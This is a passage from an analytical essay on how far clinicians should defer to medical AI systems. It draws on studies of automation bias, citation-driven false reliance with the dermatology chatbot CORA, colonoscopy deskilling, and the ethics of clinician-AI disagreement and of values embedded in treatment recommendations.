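Checking software takes attention that clinicians also need for patients and paperwork. In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey based a theory of automation bias on people's limited attention. As Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Automation complacency*, people shift their attention away from a task that a machine seems to handle well, and then know less about what is going on when the machine fails. Part of this is "learned carelessness", in which users learn from each correct output that checking was unnecessary.

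The breast-screening readers looked less often at cancers the AI had left unmarked, as this theory predicts. The evidence that time pressure increases deference is weaker. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had about twelve minutes for each case, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. Time pressure may make deference more common, but clinicians can also follow wrong advice when they aren't rushed.

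Janhonen and colleagues infer that experts are no better protected than amateurs, because success makes people careless. The mammography experiment only partly supports this, since wrong suggestions worsened the performance of even the most experienced readers, but less than that of novices.

Clinicians may not notice that they are deferring. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 crossover study in which AI improved clinicians' overall accuracy, but nearly half of the errors they made while using it were linked to misleading output. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

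More accurate software makes each check of its output harder to justify, even for a clinician with time to spare. Suppose a check takes three minutes and always catches an error if there is one, while accepting the output takes seconds. If the software is wrong once in 20 cases, finding each error takes an hour of checking on average. If it is wrong once in 200, finding each error takes ten hours. Yet an error that slips through may harm the patient as much as one from less accurate software.

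The effort needed to verify an output also depends on the kind of output. A radiologist can verify a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot. Sánchez suggests that a diagnosis in fluent prose is harder to verify, because doing so takes much the same reasoning as reaching the diagnosis independently. This is plausible, but none of the studies in the review tested it.

To check some recommendations, clinicians need facts that are not on the screen. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of discharge software that recommends physiotherapy at home for a patient who cannot walk on level ground and lives in a flat that can only be reached by stairs. A clinician can catch that error by asking where the patient lives, but not by rereading the recommendation. They argue that if nobody could examine the reasons for an output in the time available in a clinic, the software is making the decision,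 even if the vendor sells it as decision support.

### When a citation makes a wrong answer look checked

Developers of medical chatbots try to make answers easier to check by showing sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a library for relevant passages and passes them to an LLM, which composes an answer and cites the passages it used. The clinician can then read a paragraph from a guideline instead of reworking the whole problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built such a system for dermatology, called CORA, and recorded what doctors did with its citations.

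The 46 doctors worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the doctor first answered alone. The screen then showed CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted, and the doctor marked whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, the doctor kept or changed the original answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong, and the doctors received no feedback during the session.

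After the doctors saw CORA's answers, their accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed level and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones, about one for every five they corrected.

They also did fairly well on both measures of appropriate reliance. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 64.3%. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 64.6%. The 17 answers they didn't keep were among the 23 correct answers they abandoned. CORA had answered the other six questions correctly, and the paper does not explain why the doctors changed those answers. Both rates were well above zero, so these doctors were weighing the advice. They did this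 better than Küper's dermatologists, who changed their answers no more readily for good advice than for bad.

The two rates look very different after a split by whether the doctor thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| Situation | Doctor saw a supporting citation | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
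| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in only 8 of 23 decisions if a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. These cases made up only 48 of 736 decisions, so they had little effect on average accuracy. A hospital that looked only at the rise in accuracy would correctly conclude that the tool was helping, but would miss when doctors were most likely to give up a correct answer.

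It was reasonable to pay attention to the citations, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question found a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But a passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. It might confirm, for instance, that a cream treats a certain rash, when the question was whether a pregnant woman can use it. A doctor who recognises the topic may feel that the answer has been checked. The explanations in Jabbour's experiment similarly failed to protect clinicians from a biased model.

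These figures do not prove that the citations caused the doctors to defer, because supportive and unsupportive citations were not assigned at random. The doctors rated the citations themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and a doctor who already doubted the first answer might have read an ambiguous passage as support but would have switched without it. Other research suggests that citations have some effect of their own. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised people's stated trust in an LLM's answers even when the citations were random, though the participants were not medical experts.

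The numbers are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 8 of 23 is wide (17% to 53%). Some of the overall gain may have come simply from taking a second look, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The study used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough material (45.5% of the full set). Doctors who put arbitrary questions to such a system would probably see weaker citations.

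Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the causal question. It would pair right and wrong answers with a citation that supports the answer, one that contradicts it, one that only matches its topic, or no citation. If doctors abandoned right answers more often with a citation that only matched the topic than with no citation, the citation itself would be causing the harm.

### The first answer on the screen

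Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Gaube and colleagues suspected anchoring in their X-ray experiment, where participants saw the advice together with the image.

Clinicians can defer to software even after committing to their own answer. In the two dermatology studies, doctors answered before seeing the software's output, so anchoring on it cannot explain their deference. When the software wrongly contradicted a correct answer, doctors gave up that answer in 14% of cases in Küper's study and 35% with CORA. The tasks were different, so the gap may have many causes.

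The doctor's own first answer can act as an anchor too, and an LLM can lean towards a diagnosis the doctor has typed into the question. To measure how much the order matters, researchers would have to show the same advice to some clinicians before they answer and to others afterwards. Gaube, Küper and Chanda each used only one order.

### Trusting a system that has seen more patients

A doctor may see a few hundred cases of a disease in a career, while developers can train an AI system on hundreds of thousands. Deferring to wider experience is an ordinary part of medicine. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, point out that most physicians learn to work within established guidelines and classifications, and to challenge them only for a strong reason. A well-tested protocol usually draws on many more patients than an individual doctor has seen.

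Labelling advice as coming from an AI may not give it more authority, since the label made no significant difference to clinicians' accuracy in Gaube's experiment. Fluent, confident language may add to an LLM's authority, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

Physicians may have good reason to trust an AI system at first but lose that reason once they see its results. Vinas and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice that an AI system's classification was wrong when the outcomes contradicted it. They asked 105 physicians to imagine treating a fictitious rare disease with a drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had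 recovered.

Patients recovered at the same rates whatever their label, 70% with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100, where the correct rating for both was 50. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

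The physicians' own decisions may have helped to keep the labels believable. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 recoveries among the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 14 among the 30 others. The whole difference comes from who received the drug, but it makes the label appear to predict recovery. To notice this, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

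In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. A typical physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to notice that such patients recovered just as often without the drug.

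Some of this error has little to do with AI. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients would recover anyway, so the physicians might have overrated this drug without any labels. The labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the two groups, but that gap may not depend on the labels coming from an AI system. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public in an experiment that did not present the classification as AI-based. The new experiments had no group that saw the same labels from a human source. In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

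Vinas and colleagues also consider whether following the system was a sensible response to ignorance. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. This explanation is more convincing for the early treatment decisions than for the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing whether each of 60 patients recovered.

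Doctors have fewer chances to learn in a clinic. Outcomes may arrive months later or not at all. A doctor who withholds a drug from a patient expected to respond poorly never finds out whether it would have worked, and the patient may never hear that the drug was an option.

### Does reliance weaken the ability to check?

Deference might also reinforce itself. A doctor who relies on software gets less practice at the task, becomes worse at it, and is then less able to spot the software's mistakes. The doctor then has even more reason to rely on the software. Researchers have mainly tested the first part of this loop, the loss of skill, and mostly in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor inspects the bowel.

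Colonoscopy performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

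Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was running. But their own study was a before-and-after comparison, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, in January 2022, which left the centres with more room for patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustment missed. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

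The colonoscopies done with AI make the result harder to interpret. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same group of doctors achieved without AI a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials usually find that such software raises detection. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would explain the low rates in that period both with and without AI. Skill loss could also explain both rates, but only if it affected the doctors' work with the software on as well as off.

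The rate also fell unevenly. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to drop on a second measurement even if nothing else changes, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

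*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed, and measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, that final rate was no different from the starting rate, so these doctors had neither lost skill nor clearly gained any.

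Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who expect to use AI again soon may search less carefully without it, but search properly again once they stop using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues, who include Yuichi Mori, a senior researcher on the Polish study, suggest that any effect may be temporary. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, but doctors could still miss adenomas while it lasted.

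However, the Norwegian trial does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and any improvement with practice early in their careers could conceal a loss. The trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, which leaves out smaller ones that a less careful doctor might miss.

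Two other studies are mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, although changes over such a long period are hard to attribute to the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than conventionally trained doctors, but they compared only six endoscopists.

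These studies measured how many growths doctors found without AI, but not whether the doctors had become worse at catching the software's mistakes. Researchers could test that by showing endoscopists recordings in which the software misses known adenomas, before they start using it and again after a year. Sánchez searched for studies of skill loss across diagnosis in general and found direct evidence only in the Polish study.

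### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians also ignore software when it is right. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a model from Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it identified more arrests than dispatchers had, and faster, though a larger share of its alerts were false. In a randomised trial on live calls, the alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised, and the dispatchers apparently tended to disregard them.

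Nobody investigated why. Hildt suggests poor training and a lack of trust, made worse because the model's alerts came with no explanation. False alarms may also have mattered, since acting on one can send an ambulance away from somebody who needs it. The effort of checking may have contributed too, as it can when clinicians accept wrong advice. A dispatcher on a live call has no quick way to verify an unexplained alert, and may prefer to rely on what the caller is saying.

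Physicians can also fail to benefit from an LLM that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested, without testing these explanations, that physicians might have written poor prompts, anchored on their own first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them.

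Irritation may also affect whether clinicians defer. In the Norwegian trial, experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with the software than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some were reluctant to use it effectively. Some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing, and false markings could be exhausting. Fear of blame can push clinicians towards or away from deference, since they may look careless afterwards if they follow bad advice or reject good advice.

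Like Küper's dermatologists, CORA's users lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice (61) than by following bad advice (17). A less accurate system could reverse this balance. Which kind of error matters more also depends on how much harm each does, which these counts don't measure.

Making clinicians more suspicious of software would therefore not be enough. CORA's users were most sceptical when they saw no supporting citation. Without one, they kept 23 of 25 right answers when the advice was wrong, but they also rejected correct advice in 33 of the 50 cases where they had been wrong.

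## If the AI is more accurate, should the clinician defer to it?

CORA, the dermatology chatbot that cites its sources, made doctors more accurate, but they would have scored higher still by accepting every answer it gave. The counts in the study imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the doctors scored about five percentage points lower by using their own judgement. CORA had the advantage of a selected set of questions, but if something similar happens with patients, doctors who insist on using their own judgement will give some of them a wrong answer after seeing the right one.

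### The case for a duty to defer

The argument for deferring is short:

1. Clinicians owe their patients the most reliable judgement available.
2. On some tasks, an AI system's judgement is more reliable than the clinician's.
3. On those tasks, clinicians should therefore adopt the system's output.

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay in medical ethics, gives doctors little room to resist the first premise by claiming a professional right to their own judgement. A patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason or none, because it is the patient's own life. Doctors, by contrast, have discretion only because patients differ too much for general rules to cover every case. If a tool serves the patient better than the doctor's discretion does, the doctor has no right to ignore it. She may, and sometimes must, reject a particular recommendation, but she needs an argument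 that it is wrong for this patient.

The second premise, that the AI is more accurate, is a factual claim whose truth can vary by task. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, cite a system that recommended referrals for eye disease with an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists in the study. They add that the gap between such systems and clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians also had the patient's history and clinical notes, as they normally would.

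Bjerring and Busch assume that future AI systems will beat human practitioners on accuracy, reliability and knowledge, and accept that doctors would then have a duty to defer to them, other things being equal. They compare the doctor to a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan and adopts the reading of an expert, who knows more about such scans and makes fewer mistakes. If an AI system exceeds the expert in those respects, the doctor should follow the AI for the same reason. Bjerring and Busch mention two considerations that might outweigh this duty: practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, and a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care. They also set aside the known faults of existing systems, such as results that other researchers struggle to reproduce. Their paper therefore does not show that a doctor today must follow any particular product.

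Even when the AI is more reliable than the clinician, deferring to it does not always give the most reliable judgement, because she may be able to combine its answer with her own and do better than either alone. Whether she can is partly a mathematical question.

### When does overriding the AI help?

Suppose a clinician and an AI system both answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a mole is malignant. The AI is right in 90 cases, the clinician is right in 75, and both are wrong in 5. Both are therefore right in 70 cases, only the AI is right in 20, and only the clinician is right in 5. The final accuracy depends on how the clinician resolves the 25 cases where they disagree.

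| What the clinician does when she and the AI disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 75 |
| Overrides the AI in a random half of the cases | 82.5 |
| Always follows the AI | 90 |
| Overrides the AI only when she is right | 95 |

If the clinician always defers to the AI, she gets 90 answers right. Each override adds one right answer if she is right and loses one if she is wrong, so overriding helps only if she is right more than half the time. She is right in only 5 of the 25 disagreements, so an override chosen at random has a one-in-five chance of being right. If she is right in four of six overrides, she finishes with 92 right answers, but if she is right in four of ten, she finishes with 88, and her patients would have been better off if she had always deferred.

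The clinician's score can be calculated from the two rates of appropriate reliance as 70 + 20 × RAIR + 5 × RSR. RAIR is the share of the AI's 20 corrections that she accepts, and RSR is the share of her answers that she keeps in the 5 cases where she is right and the AI is wrong. With the rates of CORA's users, about 64% and 65%, she would get 86. With those of Küper's dermatologists, 10% and 86%, she would get 76, barely more than without AI. Even if she never gave up a right answer, she would have to accept more than 75% of the AI's corrections to do better than by always deferring to it. These scores are only illustrations, because clinicians' rates would probably change with a different task or a stronger system. But they show how selective a clinician has to be to improve on a much more accurate system.

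So overriding the system helps only if the clinician can tell which disagreements she is right about. Feeling sure is weak evidence, since she may have felt just as sure in the 20 cases she got wrong. Knowing something the system was never given is much better evidence. If the nurse took the blood pressure just after the patient had been running, the clinician has a specific reason to distrust that patient's risk score, even though the system is excellent on average.

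Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who criticised the discussion of automation bias in the Pakistani trial, offer a framework that divides such cases into four zones. The zones depend on how accurate the AI is relative to the clinician and how far their errors are complementary, meaning that each tends to be right where the other is wrong. The table illustrates the zones with invented numbers, again for 100 yes-or-no cases.

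| Zone | AI right | Clinician right | Both wrong | Best possible joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI more accurate, errors complementary | 90 | 75 | 5 | 95 |
| AI more accurate, errors overlap | 90 | 75 | 10 | 90 |
| Clinician more accurate, errors complementary | 75 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Clinician more accurate, errors overlap | 75 | 90 | 10 | 90 |

If the AI is more accurate and the clinician also misses every case it misses, overriding it can't help, and the time she spends weighing its answers is wasted. If she is more accurate and the AI also misses every case she misses, it can only mislead her. Her judgement can help when each gets some cases right that the other gets wrong, regardless of which is more accurate on average. A hospital that buys software usually learns how accurate it is, and perhaps how that compares with doctors' accuracy. To learn whether the errors are complementary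 in this way, the hospital would need to have the software and its own clinicians answer the same cases independently, then compare their mistakes case by case.

Counting right answers also treats all errors as equally bad. In the first example, suppose all 10 of the AI's errors are missed melanomas. The clinician misses 5 of those melanomas, and her other 20 errors are decisions to biopsy harmless moles. Deferring to the AI would spare 20 people a needless biopsy but miss 5 more cancers. Anyone who considers a missed melanoma more than four times as bad as a needless biopsy should prefer the clinician, even though her accuracy is 15 percentage points lower.

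### Disagreeing with a system that gives no reasons

A clinician who disagrees with a colleague can ask why, but many AI systems cannot give a useful answer to that question. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, argue that using machine learning brings trade-offs for clinicians' knowledge and for ethics, rather than simply improving their decisions. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a case in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently and with similar confidence.

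Philosophers call a clash between two equally competent parties a peer disagreement. On one prominent view, each party should give the other's opinion equal weight and become less confident in its own. The dermatologist can't easily decide how much weight the algorithm deserves, because she does not know how it reached its answer. Grote and Berens conclude that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several expert clinicians. Disagreeing with it would then be a little like disagreeing with a panel. That is a fair reason to take it seriously, but experts can all make the same mistake, and an algorithm trained on their opinions would learn to make it too. The dermatologist would have a better reason to defer if the algorithm had been trained on biopsy results.

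A clinician could also combine her opinion with the AI's instead of choosing between them. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" in which the clinician and the algorithm each give probabilities for the possible diagnoses, and the two sets are averaged. If a dermatologist puts the chance of melanoma at 30% and the algorithm puts it at 80%, the combined figure is 55%. This gives both equal weight, which is too much for the dermatologist if the algorithm has a clearly better record. But the weights may not affect the decision. If anything above 10% justifies a biopsy, then 30%, 55% and 80% all lead to one. The dermatologist couldn't tell that she and the algorithm agree on the next step if the tool showed only "malignant" or "benign" without a probability.

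Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that a diagnostic AI can be a doctor's peer. When two doctors disagree, each can give reasons and respond to the other's, until one convinces the other or they agree on what further evidence they need. An AI system doesn't respond to the doctor's reasons. Interpretability techniques show which features of the data influenced its output, but the doctor has to work out what those features mean medically. Since she needs a justification for dismissing the output but can't argue with the system, she alone has to justify the final diagnosis.

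One proposed solution is a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor can proceed if the AI agrees with her initial diagnosis but must get a second opinion from another physician if it contradicts her. Doctors remain responsible for every diagnosis, and their colleagues give second opinions only in disputed cases.

In the 100-case example, the rule would send 25 cases to a second physician. If she were right in 75% of them, about 89 of the 100 cases would be decided correctly, which is slightly worse than always following the AI and considerably more expensive. She would have to be right in more than 80% of the disputed cases to improve on deference, which would be difficult because another doctor has already got most of them wrong. The rule would also leave the five cases in which the doctor and the AI were both wrong, because they agreed and no second physician would review them.

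Kempt and Nagel would not regard a small loss of accuracy as decisive. They imagine a physician who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a different diagnosis but dies before the two can discuss it. They hold that the physician may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. The example separates responsibility from accuracy, but it probably would not persuade the patient, who would surely want the diagnosis most likely to be right. A second human opinion is easier to defend when the second physician can gather evidence that neither the first doctor nor the AI had, by examining the patient or ordering another test.

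This rule also depends on whether the physician makes her diagnosis before seeing the system's. Kempt and Nagel anticipate that she might look at the system's diagnosis first and then fit her own to it, which would remove the disagreement without resolving it. To prevent this, they suggest either software that gives its diagnosis only after the physician has committed to her own, or an appeal to professional ethics.

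Pozzi and colleagues group these positions into three approaches: deferring to the AI, overruling it, and seeking a second opinion. They find each suitable in some situations but none as a general policy. They also point out that the doctor and the AI may both be wrong, or both partly right, in which case choosing between them is the wrong response.

### Is a good record enough without an explanation?

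Bjerring and Busch accept that clinicians have a duty to rely on superior systems, but argue that fulfilling it can damage patient-centred care. They are concerned with "black-box" systems, whose inputs and outputs a doctor can observe but whose reasoning from one to the other no one can explain. In their invented example, a highly accurate network trained on millions of records estimates that a patient called Mary has a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. The network relies on hundreds of variables in combinations that no researcher understands. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can tell her little more than that the network is usually right.

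In a second version, the network ranks Mary's treatments by their likelihood of success. Removal of both breasts ranks well above chemotherapy and hormone treatment. Mary strongly prefers hormone treatment and wants to know why it scores so badly. The doctor can describe the side effects of each option but can't answer her question. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she lacks something she needs to make an informed decision, even though nobody has stopped her from choosing. They admit that the cases are extreme and that many medical systems will be less opaque.

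The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that this kind of opacity is not new. Bjerring and Busch quote him as saying that doctors often do not know why treatments work, and that they commonly base decisions on associations without a theory behind them. A doctor may properly prescribe a drug that has outperformed the alternatives in trials even if nobody understands its mechanism. If that is acceptable, using a validated algorithm should be too.

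Bjerring and Busch reply, first, that when a doctor doesn't understand a test, some specialist usually does, whereas nobody understands the network. Second, even where no one can explain how a drug works, the doctor can tell the patient who took part in the trials, how researchers measured the effect and how large it was. They argue that even this basic information may be missing for a black-box network, because it may rely on an unintelligible mixture of features such as education, coffee consumption and holidays in Italy.

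The reply about drugs seems weaker than they suggest. A proper validation study of Mary's network would also report who took part, how often the network was wrong and whether it was less accurate for women like her. The doctor could tell her all of this. The study wouldn't explain which facts about Mary produced her 92%, but a drug trial doesn't explain why a particular patient will respond either. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, similarly argues that rigorous validation can provide much of the explainability that doctors and patients need to make their own decisions.

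Supporters of computational reliabilism hold that evidence of an algorithm's reliability can justify confidence in its results even when its workings are hidden. But they do not claim that reliability justifies every use. Even a reliable algorithm can worsen experts' decisions, or leave a health system that depends on it less able to cope without it.

A more practical reason to want explanations is that they might help a clinician decide when to overrule the model. If an explanation showed that a chest X-ray model was responding to a hospital's label in the corner of the image, the radiologist would know to ignore the model's answer. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase clinicians'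 trust but may also make them trust wrong recommendations too much. This fits Jabbour's experiment with the biased model. An explanation that makes every answer more convincing moves the clinician closer to deference without helping her judge when the model is wrong.

*Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support* sets out three conditions that a doctor needs to exercise judgement over an AI's advice, and none of them is a full understanding of how the system works:

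- Information: an independent evaluation of the tool and its training data, and enough detail to judge whether a recommendation suits the patient in front of her.
- Competence: the ability to weigh the output against guidelines and her own findings, and to explain the result to the patient.
- Voluntariness: the freedom to depart from the recommendation when she has good reason.

In the 100-case example, a doctor who meets the first two conditions has a chance of recognising the 5 cases in which she is right. Without the third, she may recognise them and follow the AI anyway. The essay notes that fear of legal consequences could turn recommendations into near-commands, and that a short-staffed clinic may leave no time for review. It adds that a doctor often needs more and better evidence to disagree with an AI than to agree with it. Requiring stronger evidence to disagree is reasonable when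 the AI is right in 20 of 25 disagreements, but harmful when it stops her from acting on a specific fact that the system lacked.

### Do clinicians improve on the AI's own answer?

The 100-case example assumes that the AI is much more accurate than the clinician. Trials with LLMs have often found this on written cases, and have seldom found that doctors improve on the AI's performance. The trial that made the question famous, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 in late 2023, a model that is now several generations old. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%, well above the physicians with or without its help.

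That figure is less solid than the attention it received suggests. It comes from running the model three times on each of six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over unassisted physicians runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers refined their prompt in advance, while the physicians had to write their own with no training. Participants also earned points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which an LLM does consistently but a doctor with an hour for six cases may not.

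Later studies have been more favorable to combining doctors with AI. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 trial by Goh's group, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about managing patients than physicians without it, though they took longer. Systematic reviews and meta-analyses published in 2026 also found that clinicians with an LLM did better on average than those without one on several diagnostic measures. The benefit varied with the model, the type of case and the study design, and the reviewers found substantial risks of bias, including publication bias.

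These averages show that AI assistance tends to help doctors, but not that doctors using AI outperform the AI alone. In the 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone, and Bokov and colleagues describe the same result in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues.

In the largest of these comparisons, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 physicians from 98 Chinese institutions to write treatment strategies for difficult lung cancer cases. Each physician did three cases unaided, three with a searchable reference library and three with an AI system called MedGPT Clinical Explorer, which drew on the same library. Twenty senior specialists had set the requirements for a good strategy in each of the 40 cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, the physicians averaged 53.4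 unaided, 61.1 with the library and 66.3 with the AI. Physicians therefore got more than half of the AI's gain from the library alone.

The AI's own strategies scored about 19 points higher than those of the physicians it was assisting, although they were shorter. This supports deference less strongly than it appears to, because the score measures how fully a written plan covers the specialists' requirements. A surgeon may lose marks for leaving out a lung-function test that she would order routinely. No patients were treated in the study, and some of its authors worked for the company that built the system. Wang and colleagues call for studies of the system's effects on treatment decisions, workload and patient care.

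Clinicians may have done worse than the AI in these trials because they rejected good advice, as Küper's dermatologists did. If so, more deference would help. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, a 2026 paper on conflicts between physicians and algorithms, emphasises that an accurate recommendation does no good unless it changes the physician's mind when she is wrong. But the trials may also hide what doctors contribute. "AI alone" in such a trial means an AI working from a doctor's summary, after someone has taken the patient's history, examined the patient and decided which findings matter. If the AI had to work from a rushed history or a mistaken examination in a clinic, its lead might shrink, and the doctor would be most likely to notice the mistake.

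### Questions of fact and choices of treatment

The case for deference depends on accuracy, so it is strongest for questions with answers that somebody could check, such as whether a mole is malignant or what proportion of similar patients will have a stroke within ten years. If a well-tested system answers such a question better than the clinician, and she has no relevant information that the system lacks, she should probably defer, because her patient is entitled to the better estimate.

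A treatment decision involves more than questions like these. Pozzi and colleagues discuss a 75-year-old with a small clot in a lung artery, a history of bleeding from the gut and chronic kidney disease. An untreated clot in the lung can kill, but clots this small may not always need treatment, and blood thinners could cause a serious bleed. Guidelines leave the choice to the physician. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr. Parker, prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences, worried about taking blood thinners again.

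Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses. Researchers can check whether the scan showed a clot. With enough patients, they could also check how often people like this one bleed on the drug or die without it. But no test result would show that a full dose was correct for a patient who fears another bleed more than a small added risk from the clot. The system's recommendation may already assume a trade-off between these risks, which might not be the one the patient would choose.

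Second opinions from human doctors raise a similar difficulty. Bokov and colleagues cite research in which an expert's second opinion changed the treatment, in some settings more often than it changed the diagnosis. In these cases, it was not always possible to tell which opinion was more accurate.

Bjerring and Busch accept that if a system recommends the treatment most likely to eradicate a disease, but that treatment conflicts with something the patient values, doctor and patient can look for another. The duty to follow the system then gives way. One could go further and argue that the duty never existed, because a system can be an authority on what a treatment will probably do without being an authority on whether this patient should have it.

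The distinction also limits what a preference can justify. Mary's wish for hormone treatment is a good reason to give it to her, if she understands the odds and still wants it, but it isn't evidence that the treatment will work better than the network predicts. If a sympathetic doctor softens the estimate because she sees which option Mary hopes for, she overrides the AI on the one question where it was probably more accurate. Likewise, Dr. Parker could accept all the system's probabilities for clots and bleeding, share them with the patient, and still agree with the patient not to start the drug.

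## Whose values does an AI recommendation carry?

A recommendation like the one Dr. Parker received combines estimates of risk with a judgement about how bad a clot or a bleed would be. If nobody asks the patient for that judgement, it comes from whoever built or configured the software. A clinician who defers to the recommendation adopts that judgement along with the estimates, often without knowing whose it was.

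### Where value judgements enter the software

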